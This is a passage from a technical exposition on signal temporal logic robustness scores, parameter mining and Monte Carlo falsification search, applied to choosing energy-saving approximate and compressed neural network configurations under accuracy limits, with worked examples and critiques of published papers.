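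When a requirement combines clauses measured on different scales, one clause can mask the other. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (2019) calls this the scale problem. Suppose the automatic transmission described earlier must stay under 120 km/h or keep its engine below 4500 revolutions per minute. A drive that peaks at 110 km/h and 3500 revolutions per minute has margins of 10 and 1000. "Or" takes the larger margin, so the value is 1000, and changes in vehicle speed don't affect it until the engine is almost at its limit.

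Every clause in the accuracy requirements is in percentage points, but the margins still usually differ in size. With an average limit of 1 point, any network with a net loss has an average margin below 1. The hard limit can have a smaller margin only if some batch loses more than 14 of the 15 points allowed, and the soft limit only if the 80th smallest drop in 100 is above 4. Among networks that pass, the average clause will therefore usually set the overall value, which partly defeats the purpose of adding the others. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) calls the scale problem the main obstacle to finding an input that satisfies several clauses at once. A network designer also has to satisfy several clauses at once. The paper treats the clauses as separate constraints, so the search doesn't depend on one combined number.

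Small batches also make the margin coarse. With 16 images in a batch, the accuracy drop changes in steps of 6.25 points, so under a hard limit of four extra errors, or 25 points, the margin can be 6.25, 0 or −6.25, but nothing in between. Spantidi and colleagues saw similar behaviour with smaller batches, but warn that the limits would need adjusting.

The soft limit in the 2023 compression paper makes this worse because it requires no accuracy loss (d ≤ 0) on, say, 70% of batches. Under the k-th largest rule, that clause scores above 0 only if at least 70% of batches beat the baseline. A compressed network that matches the baseline on half the batches, improves on a quarter and does worse on a quarter satisfies the clause but scores 0. Changing the limit to d ≤ 3.125, or half an image, raises this network's score to 3.125 without changing the verdict on any signal.

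### Other ways to score

The simplest remedy for unequal scales is to normalise by dividing each margin by its limit. In the example, this turns 1, 8 and −0.4 into 0.2, 0.53 and −0.2. Dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, so the score remains sound, but it is no longer a distance in percentage points. The choice of divisor also determines which clause dominates, and a limit of 0 can't be used as a divisor.

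The additive score that Lidén Eddeland and colleagues tested changes the rule for "and". If both values are negative, it adds them. If both are positive, it takes 1/(1/x + 1/y), which is smaller than either. If the signs differ, it takes the smaller value, as before. Across the ten batches, always (d ≤ 5) scores −3 instead of −2, because batches 7 and 10 exceed the limit by 2 points and 1 point. One batch that is 5 points over the limit scores −5, and a hundred such batches score −500. The sign stays correct, but the size can overstate the distance. The signal that scores −3 would meet the requirement if every drop were 2 points lower. In their experiments, whether the additive or the standard score worked better depended on the system and the requirement.

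Averaging the margins is riskier. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2016) introduced an averaging score for controlling robots and similar systems. If a designer scored always (d ≤ 5) by the plain average of the ten margins, the result would be 2.6, a pass, although two batches break the limit. That average is 5 minus the average drop, so good batches make up for bad ones, just as they do in average accuracy.

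The arithmetic-geometric score avoids this by treating passes and failures separately. If any clause fails, it averages the normalised margins, counting each passing clause as 0. If every clause passes, it adds 1 to each normalised margin, takes the geometric mean (for three numbers, the cube root of their product) and subtracts 1. Every clause therefore affects the score of a passing network. Li and colleagues object that the score isn't continuous. For example, if the first two normalised margins are 0.2 and 0.53 and the third falls towards 0, the score falls towards about 0.225, then jumps to 0 when the third margin reaches 0. *Generalized Mean Robustness for Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2025) has since placed such scores in a wider family whose parameters a designer can tune.

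Smooth scores replace the minimum with a formula that has a slope everywhere, mainly for searches that follow gradients. A common choice for values x and y is:

−(1/β) × ln(e^(−βx) + e^(−βy))

The result is always below the true minimum, by up to ln(n)/β for n values, so a larger β brings it closer. With β = 1, a network with a margin of 4 on each of 100 batches scores 4 − 4.6 = −0.6 and appears to fail. With β = 10, it scores about 3.5.

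The table compares the worked example with the altered version, in which one batch loses 14 points.

| Score for the three clauses | Original: margins 1, 8, −0.4 | Altered: margins 1, 1, −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard minimum | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Minimum after normalising | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Additive | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Arithmetic-geometric, normalised | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Smooth minimum, β = 1 | −0.62 | −0.80 |

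Only the smooth minimum reflects the change. The additive and arithmetic-geometric scores can depend on several failing clauses at once, but while any clause fails, the passing clauses don't affect them.

Some smooth scores err in the other direction, giving a negative value when the requirement is met. In an example from Li and colleagues, an "eventually" clause has margins of 0.1, 0, −1 and −2. The true value is 0.1, but a common weighted average called softmax gives −0.202. Their replacement, sparse softmax, rescales the margins before weighting them, so that the largest has a fixed size. It gives 0.073, and they prove it sound if two tuning constants are large enough for the length of the signal. Chevallier and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, to verify the soundness and slope of their score. *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications*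 (2024) builds a smooth score from generalised means instead.

### Judging whether a score is sound

Proving each of the many variants sound from scratch is slow and easy to get wrong. In *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic*, Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues (2026) list conditions to check instead. They split a score into a positive part, which should be 0 unless the formula is true, and a negative part, which should be 0 unless it is false.

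For "and", the positive part must be 0 whenever either clause's positive part is 0. A minimum or a product meets this condition, but a sum does not. The negative part must be 0 when both clauses' negative parts are 0, so it can be a sum. "Always" follows the same pattern across batches. "Eventually" reverses the pattern because one successful batch is enough. Its positive part can be a sum across batches, but its negative part must be 0 if any batch succeeds. The theorem shows that any score meeting all these conditions is sound. It does not show that the conditions are necessary, although the abstract calls them necessary.

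Checking these conditions revealed an apparent error in a proof in *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2019). The paper proposes a score that adds up values over time to reward signals that satisfy a formula for longer. The counterexample is a signal with values 1, 3 and −5 and the formula not ((x ≥ 0) until (x ≥ 2)). The "until" is true at the second value, so the whole formula is false. However, the score's negative part for "until" adds the amounts by which the other two values fall short of 2, which are 1 and 7, to get −8. The "not" turns this into +8, so the score is positive even though the formula is false. The proposed repair restores the standard minimum and maximum for that part, but the score is then no longer smooth.

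The framework paper's own version of this score has another fault, which comes from smoothing. It uses a smoothed maximum of x and 0 as the positive part of a predicate, and that is above 0 even when x is negative. With β = 10, a margin of −0.1 gets a positive part of about 0.03. (The paper blames the smoothed minimum, but under its printed formulas the maximum is at fault.)

A sound score isn't necessarily useful, since a score that is always 0 never has the wrong sign. Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues tested such a score, which used minimums everywhere, on five falsification problems involving vehicles, an engine controller and a projectile. Searches using it never found a violation. Searches using the cumulative score, which stayed positive throughout, didn't find one either.

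With the standard score, the search found violations after 65, 43, 26, 55 and 352 simulations. The additive score gave the same counts except for the last, which was 365. A score that kept only the sign of each margin needed 205, 63, 127, 178 and 560, so the size of the margin helps the search. In a further test on nine transmission requirements, with ten runs each, the search succeeded in 87 of 90 runs with the standard score, 85 with the additive score and 89 with Sum-Min, which takes the smallest margin when a formula holds and adds up the shortfalls when it fails. These differences are too small to show which score is best, and the paper advises engineers to try several.

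The five main problems each set essentially one condition, such as a speed limit or an obstacle to avoid, so they barely test how well a score balances competing clauses. An accuracy requirement with three clauses and a percentage might reveal larger differences between the scores. Suppose 30 of 100 batches lose 6 points each, the rest are within 5, and the requirement is 80%-always (d ≤ 5). The 80th largest margin is −1 and stays there until ten of the 30 recover. Adding up the shortfalls of the best 80 batches, in the style of Sum-Min, is also sound and gives −10, and each batch that recovers raises this score by 1.

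## Unknown thresholds and the largest energy saving

So far, the designer has picked every limit in advance. The published queries also contain an unknown, the energy saving θ, whose value the search has to find. Formulas with unknown constants belong to parametric signal temporal logic (PSTL), which Asarin, Donzé and colleagues introduced in *Parametric identification of temporal properties* (2012). Given one recorded signal, their method computes all values of the unknowns that make the formula true.

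On the six-batch signal (1, −1, 0, 10, −2, −2), always (d ≤ θ) is true for any θ of at least 10, and 80%-always (d ≤ θ) is true for any θ of at least 1. The unknown can also be a time, as in eventually{0–θ} (d > 5), which is true for any θ of at least 3 because the batch with d = 10 comes three batches after the first.

A car or a configurable network can produce a huge number of signals. Hoxha and colleagues therefore look for the thresholds that at least one possible signal violates, a task they call parameter mining.

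### Thresholds that some behaviour violates

Their method needs the formula to be monotonic, meaning that raising θ either never lowers the robustness value or never raises it. For example, raising θ in d ≤ θ loosens the limit, so it can't lower the value, while raising θ in always{0–θ} φ adds batches on which φ must hold, so it can't raise the value. Minimums and maximums preserve the direction, so a long formula is monotonic if all its parts that contain θ change in the same direction. The formula eventually{0–θ} (d ≤ 2) and always{0–θ} (d ≤ 15) may not be monotonic, because a larger θ makes the first half easier to satisfy and the second half harder.

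The simulated automatic transmission again serves as the example, with the requirement that the engine stay at or below 4500 revolutions per minute for the first θ seconds of a 30-second drive. A larger θ makes the requirement harder to meet, so a drive that violates it at θ = 10 also violates it at every θ from 10 to 30. The task is to find the smallest θ for which some drive violates the requirement.

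A naive program would run a separate falsification search for each θ. Hoxha and colleagues instead let the optimiser choose θ and the throttle schedule together, and minimise one number:

θ + (γ + robustness value), if the robustness value is 0 or more

θ, if the robustness value is negative

The constant γ is the largest θ allowed, here 30. A drive that violates the requirement at θ = 10 scores 10. A drive that satisfies it at θ = 5 with a margin of 200 revolutions per minute scores 5 + 30 + 200 = 235. Minimising the score leads the optimiser first to a violation and then to a smaller θ, because every violation scores at most 30 and every satisfying drive scores at least 30.

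For formulas that get easier as θ rises, the optimiser maximises θ instead, and the penalty changes sign. The final formula for this case is correct, but a line in its derivation uses the largest robustness value over all behaviours instead of the smallest. Read literally, that line would mean a threshold is violated only if every drive violates it. Hoxha's thesis, *Formal Requirements-Driven Analysis of Cyber Physical Systems* (2017), repeats the error.

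With 500 tests, the search found a violation at θ = 2.45 seconds, which shows that the requirement fails for every θ from 2.45 to 30. An untried drive might still violate the requirement at a θ below 2.45. Hoxha and colleagues say explicitly that their guarantee covers only the violated thresholds.

An example in the thesis shows how far off the edge of the range can be. The thesis tested how quickly a simulated transmission could shift from second gear into first and back again. A search of about 300 tests found a case that took 0.43 seconds, but the thesis's results table gives 0.1 seconds for the same formula with searches of 1,000 tests. The formula was therefore also violated at the thresholds between 0.1 and 0.43 seconds, which the shorter search had left open.

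### What the energy query means

The 2022 query by Spantidi and colleagues has this form:

if always (energy gain ≤ θ) then (the accuracy clauses)

Energy gain is the percentage of energy that a configuration saves. Each configuration has a single gain, so "always" makes no difference. By the rule for if-then, the query's robustness value is the larger of gain − θ and the robustness value of the accuracy clauses (called the accuracy score below). As θ rises, gain − θ falls, so the query's value falls or stays the same, as in the engine example.

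Suppose there are only three configurations. A saves 10% and passes the accuracy clauses, B saves 15% and fails, and C saves 25% and passes.

| Configuration | Energy gain | Accuracy score | Query at θ = 14 | Query at θ = 20 | Query at θ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 15% | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 25% | 0.2 | 11 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Lowest value | | | 0.8 | −1 | −1 |

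All three configurations satisfy the query when θ is below 15, but B violates it when θ is 15 or more. In general, every configuration satisfies the query when θ is below the smallest gain of any failing configuration, and parameter mining returns the range of θ that starts at that gain.

Spantidi and colleagues ask in English, "What is the maximum achieved energy gain", subject to the accuracy limits. The answer is the largest gain of any passing configuration, which here is 25%, but the formula gives 15%.

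The gap would probably be much wider on a real network. Layers differ in how much error they tolerate, so a designer could apply the crudest multiplier mode to one small, sensitive layer, save almost no energy and still ruin the accuracy. A single such configuration would lower the formula's result towards zero.

Satisfying the query is also weak evidence of accuracy. At θ = 20, a network that saves 60% and gets every image wrong satisfies it with a value of at least 40, because the "if" part is false.

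A falsification program can answer the English question if the designer gives it a pessimistic claim to refute:

if energy gain ≥ θ then the accuracy requirement fails

Any violation of this claim is a configuration that saves at least θ and passes. The value is now the larger of θ − gain and the negated accuracy score. It never decreases as θ increases, so parameter mining searches for the largest violated θ, which is 25% in the example. The guarantee also becomes useful, because every threshold in the returned range comes with a configuration that achieves it. The true maximum may be higher, since the search may have missed a better configuration.

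The 2022 procedure seems to follow the English question rather than the formula. It outputs the configuration with the largest θ found, whereas mining the printed formula would look for the smallest violated θ. Spantidi and colleagues also describe a set of mined values for which the query is "guaranteed to be satisfied". That is fair for configurations whose accuracy they measured, on the batches they measured, but not for untested configurations. Hoxha and colleagues make no guarantee about untested configurations.

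### Three different aims

The two network papers take the term "falsification" from work on finding failures, and they describe the aim of their search inconsistently. A search can use the accuracy score to look for a violation, a passing configuration or the boundary between the two. The three configurations above show how much the results differ.

| Aim | What the optimiser does with the accuracy score | Configuration it picks |
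|---|---|---|
| Find a violation | makes it as low as possible | B, which fails |
| Find a passing configuration | makes it as high as possible | A, which saves 10% |
| Find the boundary | brings it as close to 0 as possible | C, which saves 25% |

According to the 2022 paper, the optimiser gradually minimises robustness. But in the paper's GoogLeNet example, robustness rises from negative to positive, and the paper explains that the optimiser used the milder multiplier mode more in order to raise it. Minimising the accuracy score would have led to ever cruder arithmetic instead. Minimising either the value of the pessimistic claim or the distance from zero would produce such a rise, but the paper doesn't make clear which quantity the program used.

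Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos (2023) are clearer. They search for robustness values close to zero, then keep only the configurations whose value isn't negative. They say any minimisation algorithm works, but give no formula for the quantity it should minimise. That quantity can't be the plain robustness value, because its minimum is usually far below zero.

Closeness to zero is also only a rough proxy for energy savings. The best configurations probably lie near the limit, but so do many bad ones. For example, a configuration that uses its whole accuracy allowance on one small, sensitive layer is at the limit but saves very little energy.

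The 2023 requirement makes this worse. Its soft limit is a drop of 0. The uncompressed baseline has exactly that drop on every batch, so it scores 0 and meets the target exactly while saving no energy. The search can choose this baseline, which uses 8 bits everywhere and no pruning.

Maximising the score has the opposite problem, because it would tend to undo the approximation. Under the 2022 requirement with an average limit of 1 point, a network with exact multiplication scores 1, and only a network that beats the baseline on average can score higher.

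### The task as constrained optimisation

The designer's actual problem is simpler to state without an if-then:

maximise the energy gain, subject to accuracy score ≥ 0

A score of 0 means that the network meets these accuracy requirements, although it is inconclusive for STL formulas in general. The requirements contain only "at most" limits combined using "and", "always" and relaxed always, so the score is 0 or more exactly when the network meets them.

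Khalil and Hoque (2025), in *TOGGLE*, state the compression of language models in this way. They minimise an estimated computing cost, subject to a minimum robustness value for each of several requirements on each test prompt. One requirement is that the compressed model's probabilities for the next word stay close to the original's at every step. Each requirement has its own minimum, so a large margin on one can't hide a small margin on another, and the designer can demand a safety margin by setting a minimum above 0. (Khalil and Hoque set them all to 0.)

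They estimate energy use by multiplying the number of weights in each part of the model by the fraction left after pruning and by the bit width. If half of a part's weights are pruned and the rest are stored in 4 bits, its estimate is 0.5 × 4/16, or one eighth, of the estimate for an unpruned 16-bit version. This is only a proxy for measured energy use, and hardware that can't skip zero weights or exploit 4-bit numbers would save less.

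An ordinary optimiser needs a single number to minimise. The trick from parameter mining works here too:

minus the energy gain, if the accuracy score is 0 or more

minus the accuracy score, if it is negative

For the three configurations, this gives −10 for A, 1 for B and −25 for C, so C is the best. As long as passing configurations save some energy, they all rank ahead of every failing one. Failing configurations rank by how close they are to passing, which guides the optimiser until it finds an acceptable one. The value jumps at the boundary between passing and failing, so this version suits optimisers that compare values rather than those that follow slopes.

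Other compression research often fixes the resources and maximises quality. *AutoCompress* (2026), for example, prunes language models to meet limits on response time, memory and number of weights, while keeping as much of the original quality as possible. A designer with a fixed memory chip needs this approach, but one with a fixed accuracy requirement needs to minimise resources instead.

### The Pareto front

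Designers who haven't settled on a limit may prefer to see the whole trade-off. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates. The table lists five invented configurations, with a hard limit of 15 points on every batch.

| Configuration | Average drop (points) | Worst batch (points) | Energy gain | Meets the hard limit |
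|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.3 | 6 | 12% | yes |
| E | 0.6 | 8 | 22% | yes |
| F | 0.7 | 5 | 20% | yes |
| G | 0.5 | 18 | 26% | no |
| H | 0.9 | 14 | 30% | yes |

Spantidi and Anagnostopoulos build their front from average drop and energy gain. Among the configurations that meet the hard limit, the front consists of D, E and H. It excludes F because E beats F on both measures. The designer can read off the largest energy saving for any average limit, such as 22% for a limit of 0.7. The 2023 paper does this for limits of 0.5, 1 and 2 points to get its three operating modes.

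The program has to remove the failures before it builds the front. G dominates E, so if G is still in the pool, it eliminates E. When the program then removes G for breaking the hard limit, only D and H are left, and the designer with a limit of 0.7 gets 12% instead of 22%.

This kind of front also leaves out F, even though F's worst batch loses only 5 points, against 8 for E. A designer of a driving system might give up two percentage points of energy saving for that. The hard limit does not distinguish the two because both are well within it. Adding the worst batch's loss as a third measure would put F back on the front.

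*Multi-Objective Structured Pruning of LLMs for Latency and Model Size Optimization* (2026) first finds a front of pruned language models, then uses them as the starting point for a second search for how much to prune in each layer that keeps response time within a limit.

Hoxha and colleagues use "Pareto front" in a different sense, for formulas with several unknown thresholds, such as a limit on vehicle speed and another on engine speed. Their front is the boundary of the region of threshold combinations that some drive violates. The 2022 paper refers to a Pareto front "in the parameter space", but its query has only one unknown, so a front in that sense is a single number. A trade-off curve needs a second measure, such as average accuracy.

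### What is left for the logic

Once the task is a constrained optimisation, the formula no longer needs θ, and the program can record each configuration's energy gain directly. The logic still supplies the constraint and its score, and it keeps the requirement separate from the search. A designer can add a deadline for recovery after a bad batch by changing the formula, without changing the optimiser.

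PSTL is arguably more useful for the accuracy limits than for energy, because it is unclear where a limit of 5 or 15 points should come from. In *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models*, Jin, Donzé and colleagues describe the same difficulty in industry, where requirements are often vague, changing or unknown. The engineer supplies a formula with blanks. According to the slides *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Models*, a program fills the blanks with the tightest values that hold on the recorded signals, then searches for behaviour that violates the completed formula. If it finds a counterexample, it adds it to the recordings and tries again.

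The first half of that procedure works on a single finished network without a search. For the ten-batch signal in the earlier worked example, (1, 0, 2, −1, 4, 3, 7, 0, 2, 6), the tightest limits are 4 points on at least 80% of batches, 7 points on every batch and 2.4 points on average. A designer could publish those three numbers next to the energy saving, and a buyer could compare them with the limits the application needs.

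## Expected Robustness Guided Monte Carlo

Spantidi and colleagues searched for network configurations with the optimiser Expected Robustness Guided Monte Carlo (ERGMC). Monte Carlo methods rely on random sampling, and ERGMC applies them to systems that behave randomly, such as an engine with noisy sensors. Abbas and colleagues drafted its predecessor in 2011 and published it in 2013. That earlier method is a falsifier for deterministic systems, which always respond to the same input in the same way.

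### How the 2013 falsifier moves

The falsifier takes a random walk through the possible inputs, favouring those with low robustness values. It starts from an arbitrary input, proposes a new one, runs the system on it and computes its robustness value. If that value is no higher than the current input's, the falsifier moves to the new input. If it is higher, the falsifier moves there with a probability that depends on the size of the increase. It repeats these steps until the robustness value falls below a threshold (0 for a violation) or the budget runs out.

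The probability of accepting a proposal is:

min(1, exp(−β × (new value − old value)))

Suppose the current value is 0.6, the new one is 1.0 and β is 5. The difference is 0.4, so the probability of accepting the new input is exp(−2), or about 13.5%. With β = 1 it would be 67%, and with β = 20 it would be 0.03%. A program that never accepted a worse input would get stuck at the first local minimum it reached, an input whose neighbours all score higher, even if a much lower value existed elsewhere.

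The table shows the steps of an invented search with β = 5. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the proposal if the number is no larger than the acceptance probability.

| Current value | Proposed value | Probability of accepting | Random number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 100% | 0.71 | move |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 13.5% | 0.40 | stay |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 60.7% | 0.22 | move |
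| 0.7 | 0.2 | 100% | 0.93 | move |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 100% | 0.15 | move, violation found |

The right β depends on the units. If someone recorded accuracy as a fraction instead of in percentage points, the difference of 0.4 would become 0.004. With β = 5, the program would accept the worse input 98% of the time and search almost at random.

In simulated annealing, the classic version of this method, β rises during the search, so the program accepts bad moves freely at first and less often later. The name comes from the slow cooling of metal, and 1/β corresponds to temperature. Abbas and colleagues instead aim for about one accepted proposal per rejected one. They raise β when the program accepts too many proposals and lower β when it accepts too few.

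The method also adjusts the size of the steps. Small steps change the robustness value only slightly, so the program accepts most of them but explores slowly. The proposal scheme, called hit-and-run, picks a random direction, works out how far the search can go each way without leaving the allowed region, and picks a distance within that range.

For an approximate multiplier, the allowed region is limited because a layer's mode shares can't be negative or total more than 100%. Suppose a layer sends 50% of its multiplications to mode M1 and 20% to M2, and the random direction changes these shares by 0.6 and 0.8 per unit of step length. The step length can then be anything from −0.25, where the M2 share reaches zero, to about 0.21, where no exact multiplications remain. A step of 0.1 gives 56% for M1, 28% for M2 and 16% for exact multiplication. In a whole network, one step changes the shares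 in every layer at once.

### What the random walk guarantees

If the program never stopped, it would visit each input with a frequency proportional to exp(−β × robustness value). With β = 5, it would visit an input with a value of 0.6 about 7.4 times as often as one with a value of 1.0. Abbas and colleagues prove this for a finite set of inputs, which includes any set of inputs a computer can store. The proof requires that the proposals can eventually reach every input and don't lock the walk into a fixed cycle.

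The simple acceptance rule also requires a step and its reverse to be equally likely. Hit-and-run can break this condition near the edge of the allowed region, where there is more room on one side. More general versions of the rule correct for the unequal probabilities. The proof assumes a fixed β, so it doesn't strictly cover a search that keeps adjusting β and the step size.

The result also doesn't show how long the search must run. Abbas and colleagues warn that the time needed is "invariably large" and grows with the number of possible inputs. They say they can't guarantee that a finished search has reached the lowest robustness value.

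Fainekos (2017), in *Specification guided testing and verification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, notes that convergence also requires the bad behaviour to have nonzero measure, that is, to occupy some volume of the search space. If a car failed only when the throttle was at exactly 50, random sampling from a continuous range would almost surely never find the failure.

### Guided search against blind search

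Abbas and colleagues compared the falsifier with uniform random search, which picks every input independently, without using the scores. The test problems involved the automatic transmission described earlier and a delta-sigma modulator, a circuit that converts analogue signals to digital ones. Each method made 100 attempts at each problem, with up to 1,000 tests per attempt. The table gives the number of attempts that found a violation.

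| Problem | Guided search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission, requirement 1 | 97 | 100 |
| Transmission, requirement 2 | 96 | 100 |
| Transmission, requirement 3 | 51 | 0 |
| Transmission, requirements 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Modulator, inputs within ±0.45 | 84 | 81 |
| Modulator, inputs within ±0.40 | 58 | 40 |
| Modulator, inputs within ±0.35 | 21 | 1 |

Guidance helped most when violations were rare. When they were common, random search did at least as well on the transmission and took less time on average, probably because the guided search sometimes got trapped in local minima. Restarting from a new random input would help, but the experiment didn't use restarts.

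In a second set of tests, the requirements also depended on discrete states, such as the current gear. On one transmission requirement, the guided search succeeded in 94 attempts, compared with 55 for random search. On the hardest navigation problem, the better of two guided versions succeeded in 47 attempts, compared with 5 for random search.

The paper also reports that, when neither method finds a violation, guided search reaches lower robustness values than random search. This is true for the transmission, where the lowest values averaged 5.95 for guided search and 6.06 for random search on requirement 4, and 0.41 and 0.57 on requirement 5. On the modulator, however, failed guided attempts ended with higher average values than failed random ones (0.04 and 0.01 on the easiest version). The modulator comparison is not quite fair to either method, because different numbers of attempts failed.

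Fainekos gives a more extreme example, using a model of an engine's air and fuel control. Random search found no violation in 500,000 tests, while simulated annealing found one after 4,982. The offending value was 0.5000226, just over the limit of 0.5. This is one reported search, and a search from another starting point could have taken far more or far fewer tests.

These results are decent evidence that robustness values can guide a search, but weaker evidence that they can guide a search of a neural network with 50 or 100 tests. In one example, the transmission's input had only seven adjustable values, and the guided search found a violation after 41 simulations. A 20-layer network with two free mode shares per layer has 40 such values.

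### From one value to an average

The 2013 falsifier requires the system to be deterministic, but many real systems aren't. *Temporal logic robustness guided testing for cyber-physical systems* (2016), an Arizona State University patent application covering this kind of search, lists actuator effects, sensor readings, arrival rates and component failures as sources of randomness.

In *Robustness-guided temporal logic testing and verification for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014), Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues therefore changed the quantity being minimised. According to the abstract, they search for the operating conditions with the worst expected robustness, which is the average robustness over all random outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If three equally likely outcomes have robustness values of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, the expected robustness is 0.2.

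The search uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, the same family of random-walk methods as the 2013 falsifier. Each step in a Markov chain depends only on the current state. According to the abstract, finite-time guarantees describe the quality of the solution after a limited number of simulations, but the abstract doesn't include the guarantees or the algorithm's steps.

The case study was a detailed engine model with a requirement on the air-to-fuel ratio. An example of such a requirement, from Fainekos's slides, is that whenever the normalised ratio leaves the range from 0.9 to 1.1, it must return within one second and stay there for at least one second. This has the same form as the lasting-recovery requirement for accuracy.

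Instead of averaging over noise, a search can choose the noise values. In tests of an artificial pancreas, which Fainekos also describes, the search could choose about 120 sensor errors, each up to 20 milligrams per decilitre. A violation found this way shows that some combination of errors causes a failure, but that combination might almost never occur. Expected robustness takes likelihood into account, but averaging can hide a rare failure.

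### Expected robustness and the chance of failure

Some runs can fail the requirement even when the average robustness is positive. The table shows three invented configurations of a network, each run 100 times on hardware that makes random errors.

| Configuration | Robustness values | Share of runs that fail | Expected robustness | Average of the worst 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 in 90 runs, −4 in 10 | 10% | 5 | −4 |
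| Q | 0.5 in every run | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| T | 1 in 95 runs, −30 in 5 | 5% | −0.55 | −14.5 |

A search for the lowest expected robustness would rank Q as worse than P, even though Q never fails and P fails one run in ten. T has a negative average robustness although it passes 95% of the time.

*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) notes that risk can mean a probability of failure, or an expected value, variance or other summary of a distribution of costs. The paper concentrates on tail risk, which describes the bad end of the distribution. The last column of the table measures tail risk, and ranks configuration T as the worst and Q as the best.

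Winqvist (2018), in *Test Design Based on Model Mismatch for Controlled Systems*, summarises the argument made in 2014 that the failure probability alone may not be enough information for some applications, because two designs can satisfy a requirement to different degrees. If two networks both passed all 100 runs, the failure share would be 0% for each, but expected robustness would show which network satisfied the requirement by a wider margin on average.

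Abbas and colleagues recommend combining ERGMC with statistical model checking, which runs a random system many times to estimate how likely it is to meet a requirement. ERGMC would be used to choose where to look, and statistical model checking to estimate the failure rate there.

Expected robustness does limit the failure rate when the robustness value has a known maximum. Let p be the share of runs that fail and u the highest possible value. Failing runs contribute at most 0 to the average and the others at most u, so the average can't exceed (1 − p) × u. Rearranging gives:

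p ≤ 1 − (expected robustness / u)

If an accuracy requirement has an average limit of 1 point, u is 1 for any network that never beats the baseline on average. An expected robustness of 0.8 then means that at most 20% of runs fail. This is a weak bound for a safety requirement, and it is weaker still when the expected robustness is estimated from a few runs.

*Robustness Guided Temporal Logic Testing of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fainekos, 2013), Arizona State University's summary of the invention, lists a lower likelihood of failure "within a guaranteed probability" as one benefit. Minimising expected robustness doesn't by itself provide that. A finite-time guarantee concerns the probability that the search returns a nearly optimal answer, not the probability that the system fails.

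### How a finite-time guarantee works

*Stochastic optimization on continuous domains with finite-time guarantees* (Lecchini-Visintini, Lygeros and Maciejowski, 2009) had already proved guarantees for Markov chain Monte Carlo searches that optimise an expected value. Earlier results for continuous settings showed only that simulated annealing finds the optimum as the number of steps goes to infinity (Lecchini-Visintini, 2007, *Simulated Annealing*). The 2009 theorem shows what such a guarantee requires, whether or not the 2014 paper relied on it.

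The method maximises a score between 0 and 1. For falsification, a designer would rescale the robustness values so that the lowest possible value becomes 1 and the highest becomes 0. For each proposed setting, the program does J independent random runs, adds a small constant δ to each score and multiplies the results. If a step and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, the program accepts the proposal with probability min(1, new product / old product).

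The program multiplies the scores because, for independent runs, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values. In the long run, it therefore visits each setting with a frequency proportional to (U + δ)^J, where U is the setting's expected score. The number of runs, J, plays the same role as β in the 2013 falsifier. With δ = 0.1, the program visits a setting with an expected score of 0.8 1.3 times as often as one with 0.6 if J = 1, about 12 times if J = 10, and 80 billion times if J = 100.

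The guarantee uses a particular definition of a good answer. An answer counts as nearly optimal if no more than a fraction α of the search space beats it by more than ε. Once the walk has settled into its long-run pattern, the current setting is nearly optimal with probability at least σ, provided that:

J ≥ ((1 + ε + δ) / ε) × [ln(σ / (1 − σ)) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln((1 + δ) / δ)]

With ε = 0.01, α = 0.01 and σ = 0.99, the best choice of δ is about 0.15, which gives J = 1,540 runs for every proposed setting.

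If the search stops early, the walk hasn't fully settled into its long-run distribution. The guaranteed confidence is therefore σ minus the distance between the walk's current and long-run distributions, where the distance is between 0 and 1. If σ is 0.99 and the distance is 0.2, the guaranteed confidence is 0.79.

The method makes only mild assumptions about the score. The search space must have a finite size, and the expected score must exist and lie between 0 and 1, but the score doesn't have to be smooth. Showing how quickly the walk settles is harder. For the simplest proposal scheme, which picks every new setting uniformly at random, Lecchini-Visintini and colleagues give a general bound on the number of steps that grows like ((1 + δ)/δ)^J. With the values above, the bound exceeds 10^1,300 steps. They call this scheme naive, and the bound covers the worst case, so real searches can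 settle much sooner.

Their own experiment shows the usual scale of such a search. They maximised a noisy function of just two variables, running the walk 2,000 times for 10,000 steps each. With J = 300, all 2,000 walks ended within 0.1 of the best possible score. With J = 100, each walk used a million noisy measurements. The success rate levelled off early, so fewer steps might have been enough, but the search still used far more than 100 runs.

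### Why a fixed network has nothing to average

A trained network with fixed settings gives the same labels for the same images every time. The approximate multipliers are also predictable, because they always leave out the same rows for the same inputs. A configuration's accuracy signal is therefore identical on every run, and its expected robustness equals its robustness value. ERGMC then reduces to the ordinary kind of search that Abbas and colleagues published in 2013, and repeating a run wastes time. Spantidi and colleagues describe no averaging over repeated runs in their 2022 paper.

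Averaging would become useful if a designer deliberately introduced randomness. One option is to shuffle the test images into new batches for every run. This changes the accuracy drops on individual batches but not the average over the whole test set. Since the average clause usually sets the robustness value of a passing network, reshuffling would often leave that value unchanged. Drawing a new random sample of images from a larger collection would change the values of all three clauses. Hardware whose errors depend on temperature or voltage would also produce different signals from run to run.

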